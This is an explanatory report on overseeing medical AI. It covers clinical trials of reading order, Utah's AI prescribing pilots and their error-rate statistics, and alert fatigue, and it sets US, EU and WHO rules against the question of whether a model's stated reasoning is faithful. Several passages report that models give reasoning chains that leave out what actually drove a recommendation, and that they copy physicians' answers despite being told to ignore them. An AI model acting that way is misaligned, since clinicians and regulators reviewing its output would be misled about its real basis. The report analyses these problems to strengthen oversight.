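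In this trial, the overall gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the judge-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points. The AI-first group was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though that difference could be due to chance.

In this trial, showing physicians the AI's view first worked well with an AI that scored 87% on its own. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects physicians from bad advice.

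A second opinion from an AI can make a physician's answer better or worse. When physicians judged first and then saw the AI's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI also made factual errors that a reader could catch. It described one patient as having a fever, and a physician pointed out that the case notes did not say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and the AI agreed that this was not technically a fever.

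The weakest part of the physician-first design was that physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The overlap between the lists showed that the AI then tended to repeat their diagnoses, sometimes even when instructed to ignore them. Its suggested next steps fully overlapped with the physician's in 52% of the sampled cases, compared with 24% when the AI answered first. In a better design, the physician would record an answer, the AI would receive only the case, and both answers would be revealed together. That would prevent copying, but the physician and the AI could still make the same mistake independently.

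### Checking a sample afterwards

A second Utah pilot shows how a state can reduce review step by step. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

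In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the second stage ends with the 500th patient, but ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describe it as covering about 500 further patients, which would make about 600 in all.

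Suppose the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases. The true rate could still be above zero, because a system with occasional errors can have a lucky run. If each prescription has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* prescriptions is:

P(no errors in *n* cases) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

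Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, 100 cases in a row would be error-free only about one time in 20. The bound falls to 0.6% after 500 cases without an error and 0.5% after 600. The actual rate could be far lower than the bound.

The calculation assumes that the physicians recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the bounds double to about 6% and 1.2%. Some errors may not show up in the material they review. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and if the AI failed to ask about pregnancy, the physician would have no answer to check. A reviewer who looks at a prescription the next day can't see a reaction that develops three weeks later, although the weekly check-ins with patients might reveal it.

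The 0.6% upper bound also assumes that later patients resemble the first 500. If only 20 of those had very dark skin, finding no errors among them would leave an upper bound of about 14% for that group. The 0.6% bound also requires errors to be independent. A single software fault could affect every patient with a particular allergy, so the first 500 cases might contain none of these errors and the next 500 a dozen. If the company changes the model, the earlier cases are no longer a reliable guide to its error rate.

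The repeat-prescription pilot has partly addressed the problem of unlike cases. Doctronic could originally apply to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That averaged little more than one prescription for each of the 191 drugs on its list. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250, so if reviewers found no errors in a group's 250, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.2%. A rarely used drug within a group could still go almost unchecked.

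Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. This is far more evidence than 500 patients can provide, but it comes from the company. The agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were, which could range from the strength of a cream to a missed skin cancer.

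### Why rare harms escape

Suppose the acne system causes serious harm to one patient in 2,000. The chance that none of the first 500 patients is harmed is 0.9995 to the power 500, or about 78%, so the pilot would most likely move to its third stage with no serious harm recorded. If the service then treated 100,000 people, about 50 would be seriously harmed.

Physicians checking a weekly sample would be slow to find the problem. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, one in 2,000 of them harmful, and physicians checked 50 a week, the sample would include a harmful one about once every 40 weeks on average. By then, about 20 patients would have received one. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, and physicians would be more likely to find it if they chose cases with unusual features instead of sampling purely at random.

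A small audit can easily miss unsafe advice. Before the large study, Penda's staff examined 100 randomly chosen responses from an earlier version of AI Consult. One case had too little information to judge, and they found nothing unsafe in the other 99. In the later trial, the expert panel rated 1.1% of red-alert advice as clearly unsafe and inappropriate. If the earlier version had given unsafe advice at that rate, an audit of 99 responses would have found none about a third of the time. The earlier version's rate may have been different, since red alerts concern more worrying cases and Penda had redesigned the tool.

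Larger trials have the same difficulty with deaths and hospital admissions. There were 33 such events among patients in the Kenyan trial, and the reviewers attributed none to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this finding can't rule out rare harms. Simulations based on their results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

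### Tired reviewers and lost skill

Reviewers may start to ignore warnings when there are too many. At the start of Penda's study, 45% of visits in the AI group initially triggered a red alert. During testing, acknowledging one alert could set off another before the clinician had finished writing, causing a run of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda fixed that fault. It also relaxed its rules on missing details in a patient's history, because clinicians couldn't realistically act on every alert about them.

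The clinicians' poor response to correct alerts in the randomised trial is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Checking whether the same clinician ignores more alerts late in a shift, or after a series of false ones, would provide stronger evidence. Raising the alert threshold reduces the number of alerts but also lets more real errors pass without one.

Physicians who rely on AI over years may gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes, which would weaken every form of human review. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that after doctors became used to AI help with colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths less often when working without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. It also concerned detecting growths in images, and reading a written argument may affect skill differently.

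Some evidence from Penda suggests that clinicians can also learn from AI. During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. To tell the difference, researchers would have to remove the tool and check whether the clinicians still made fewer errors.

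Judging each case before seeing the AI's answer may help physicians keep their skills, because they still have to work out the case themselves. The teammate trial did not test this, and each physician took part for about an hour. Checking a small sample gives the least practice, and a physician who sees a few routine acne prescriptions a week may be poorly prepared for an unusual one.

### Who is responsible for an error

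Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, even if no one read it before the AI issued it. The state's rules allow that physician to approve prescriptions individually or by setting the protocol the AI follows. In the third stage of the acne pilot, the named physician may therefore be responsible for a prescription they have never seen.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes the company, Nolla, fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability for medical harm from the AI's output. Companies in the pilots must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own funds. An injured patient can therefore seek compensation from the company, but these terms don't settle how to divide the blame among the company, the physician who approved the protocol and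 the one who checked the weekly sample.

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert from AI Consult and continues anyway may have a good reason, such as a test result that the model didn't have. If the patient then comes to harm, the alert can make the decision look careless, whereas following bad advice may look easier to defend. That could push clinicians to accept warnings they would otherwise question, which would make their review less valuable.

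## What do laws and regulators require of an AI model's stated reasons?

Laws on medical AI in the United States and the European Union mostly concern whether a person can review a model's output and who makes the final decision. None of the rules in the table expressly requires the model's stated reasons to be faithful, though the US rules on decision-support software come close.

| Rule | Legal force | Main point about reasons and review |
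|---|---|---|
| US device law, section 520(o)(1)(E) | Binding | Exempts software only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations |
| US guidance on that section | Recommendation | Show the inputs, the method, the test results and any gaps in the patient's data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output and override it |
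| California's SB 1120 | Binding since January 2025 | A licensed clinician must decide before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary |
| World Health Organization guidance | Recommendation | Governments should assess models before use and require independent audits afterwards |

### The US exemption for decision-support software

Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device under US law, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The text of section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, on the government publications site govinfo, contains four conditions:

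1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical studies or practice guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
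4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt. A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first, however good its explanations are. The FDA can also end a function's exemption if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Before doing so, it must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments, and consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the output.

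A product that loses the exemption isn't banned, but it has to meet the rules for devices. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through this process, describes an UpDoc system that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol inside the system governs what it does. This design largely avoids the problem of unfaithful reasoning, because anyone can read the protocol.

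### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), which is final but nonbinding guidance. Developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA issued the latest text on January 29, 2026, with a small correction to the January 6 version.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected. It should put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. A chain of thought several thousand words long would probably fail to do this. The advice on this condition does not mention chains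 of thought.

The FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when a decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and automation bias increases under pressure. In one of its examples, software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is a device even if its reasons are excellent. The exemption better fits slower decisions, such as choosing among treatments for arthritis.

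Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the 2026 revision as more permissive than the 2022 version, which critics had accused of adding conditions that were not in the statute. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and previous treatment. The FDA could withdraw this enforcement policy without a new law. The policy also makes the fourth condition more important, since a clinician who sees only one option has no alternatives to compare it with.

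### Whether an unfaithful chain can be the basis

A model may recommend a treatment and write a medically sound chain of reasoning that did not produce the recommendation. The best argument for accepting the chain as the basis for the recommendation starts from the purpose of the fourth condition, which is to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software. If a physician checks the cited test results against the patient's record, reads the cited guideline and finds that both support the treatment, the physician is relying on the evidence, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation.

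Some of the FDA's examples support this view. In one, exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines behind them, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and reports any missing information. A model could write all of this in a chain of reasoning that had no effect on its choice, and the physician could still check all of it.

The best argument against accepting the chain of reasoning is that the physician can't learn what led to the recommendation. A model might take a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter and leave the letter out of its reasons, as models often did with suggested answers in hint tests. Checking the cited facts would not reveal the letter's influence. The chain may also omit findings that point to another disease.

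The guidance also supports this side. In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device, partly because the clinician has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". An unfaithful chain could name the wrong variables, which may be worse than naming none because the clinician would have less reason to look further. The FDA also describes the condition as reviewing the basis for "the recommendations presented by the software". On that reading, the software has to let clinicians review the actual basis for its recommendations, not just a plausible one.

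The second argument is stronger if a developer offers the chain as the only basis. The developer could provide better evidence by reporting perturbation tests that show which inputs changed the recommendation. These results would fit in the description of testing that FDA guidance already recommends, although it does not call for this particular test.

All four of the statute's conditions depend on what the software is intended to do, so one unfaithful chain would not necessarily turn an exempt product into a device. A developer would find it harder to defend a product if it knew that the product's chains regularly left out decisive influences and still presented those chains as the reasons for its recommendations.

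### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers most sectors, requires transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI-based medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act separately lists sensitive uses of AI, including triaging emergency patients, pricing health insurance and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

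Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

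Neither article mentions chains of thought. A hospital might argue that an unfaithful chain prevents its staff from interpreting the output correctly. The developer might reply that staff only need to know what the recommendation means and how often it is right. The developer's position would be safer if the instructions warned that the chain is not a verified account of how the system reached its answer.

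These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, medical software must still meet the EU's medical device law, including its requirements for clinical evidence.

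A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the language model inside a diagnostic product would probably count as a significant change, so this exception may not last long for products that companies update often.

The AI Act and device law are meant to work together. A manufacturer can build the AI requirements into its existing quality system, and a medical device that also appears in Annex III goes through the assessment procedure in device law. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law and other product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14, provided the overall level of protection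 does not fall.

A European Commission (2025) proposal to revise medical device law would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, any duty to make their output interpretable would have to come from device law.

### Insurance denials in US states

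Section 520(o) also excludes administrative software for health care facilities, including software that determines eligibility for benefits, from the definition of a device. State insurance law is therefore a more important limit than device law on AI that helps decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

California's SB 1120 prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer can still use AI in its reviews, but the software can't base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients. Regulators must be able to inspect the software, and the insurer must review its performance periodically.

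Other states have passed similar laws. Texas prohibits using automated systems to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Suppose an insurer's model writes that a patient does not need a scan because six weeks of physiotherapy should come first. Under the California law, the physician must consider the patient's circumstances, such as new weakness in one leg that would make waiting dangerous. The law does not require the model's explanation to be faithful, and it can't guarantee that a physician with hundreds of cases will review each case carefully. The inspection rule may therefore matter as much as the signature, since an audit could reveal that the model recommends denial more often for patients from certain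 hospitals, even if no explanation mentions the hospital.

These laws also leave out many patients. Large US employers often have health plans in which they pay workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law generally prevents states from applying insurance rules to those plans.

### World Health Organization guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance contains more than 40 non-binding recommendations for governments and developers. It warns about automation bias and recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for health care.

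It also recommends that independent auditors examine models after they are released on a large scale and publish the results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. This addresses faithfulness more directly than requiring models to display their reasons would, because auditors can compare the advice given to thousands of similar patients and find an influence that no single explanation mentions.

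WHO's 2021 guidance on AI in health includes explainability among its six principles and recommends adapting explanations to their audience. Adapting an explanation helps people understand it but does not make it an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

### Patient chatbots

The US exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients, because the third and fourth conditions both require a health care professional. The FDA treats such software as a device, and its examples include a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. But under other policies, the FDA does not enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software.

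Whether a general chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a company's description may not settle the question if its product in practice tells people what to do about their symptoms.

In August 2026, the FDA requested comments on this kind of problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The paper suggests judging risk by how strongly the output directs action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics reports that patient-facing software might also count as riskier because patients can't check the output.

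The paper proposes testing ten areas, including false confidence, premature closure and whether the model recognises emergencies. Faithfulness is not one of them, although testing whether answers stay consistent when a question is reworded could expose some hidden influences.

In the EU, a chatbot that its developer does not intend for medical purposes is generally not a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 would not normally apply to it. Its developer must still make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but this duty doesn't require the chatbot to give reasons. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, because the July regulation left the Act's general start date unchanged, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. SB 1120 applies to insurers' coverage decisions, not to a chatbot's advice to a patient.

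### Public agencies

A public agency that uses AI to decide who can receive a healthcare service will have to follow the EU's rules for high-risk systems. When such a decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives them the right to have the agency explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Copying the model's step-by-step reasoning into that explanation would be risky, because the reasoning might leave out a factor that affected the result. The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the high-risk classification, so people may be unable to use it before December 2027.

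Annex III does not list epidemic forecasting or decisions about closing schools. The US exemption also fits poorly because it concerns decisions about individual patients, and SB 1120 does not cover a health department's decisions about an outbreak. The WHO recommendations are relevant but optional. None of these rules therefore requires an agency to check a model's reasoning, even when it uses that reasoning in a decision that affects millions of people.

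Under ordinary administrative law, US federal agencies must give reasons for many of their decisions, and courts can reject reasons that were not the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. Officials who used a model's argument to hide a different motive would face the same objection. But this rule concerns the officials' reasons, so if they sincerely relied on the model's argument, it would not matter to the court whether that argument had produced the model's recommendation.
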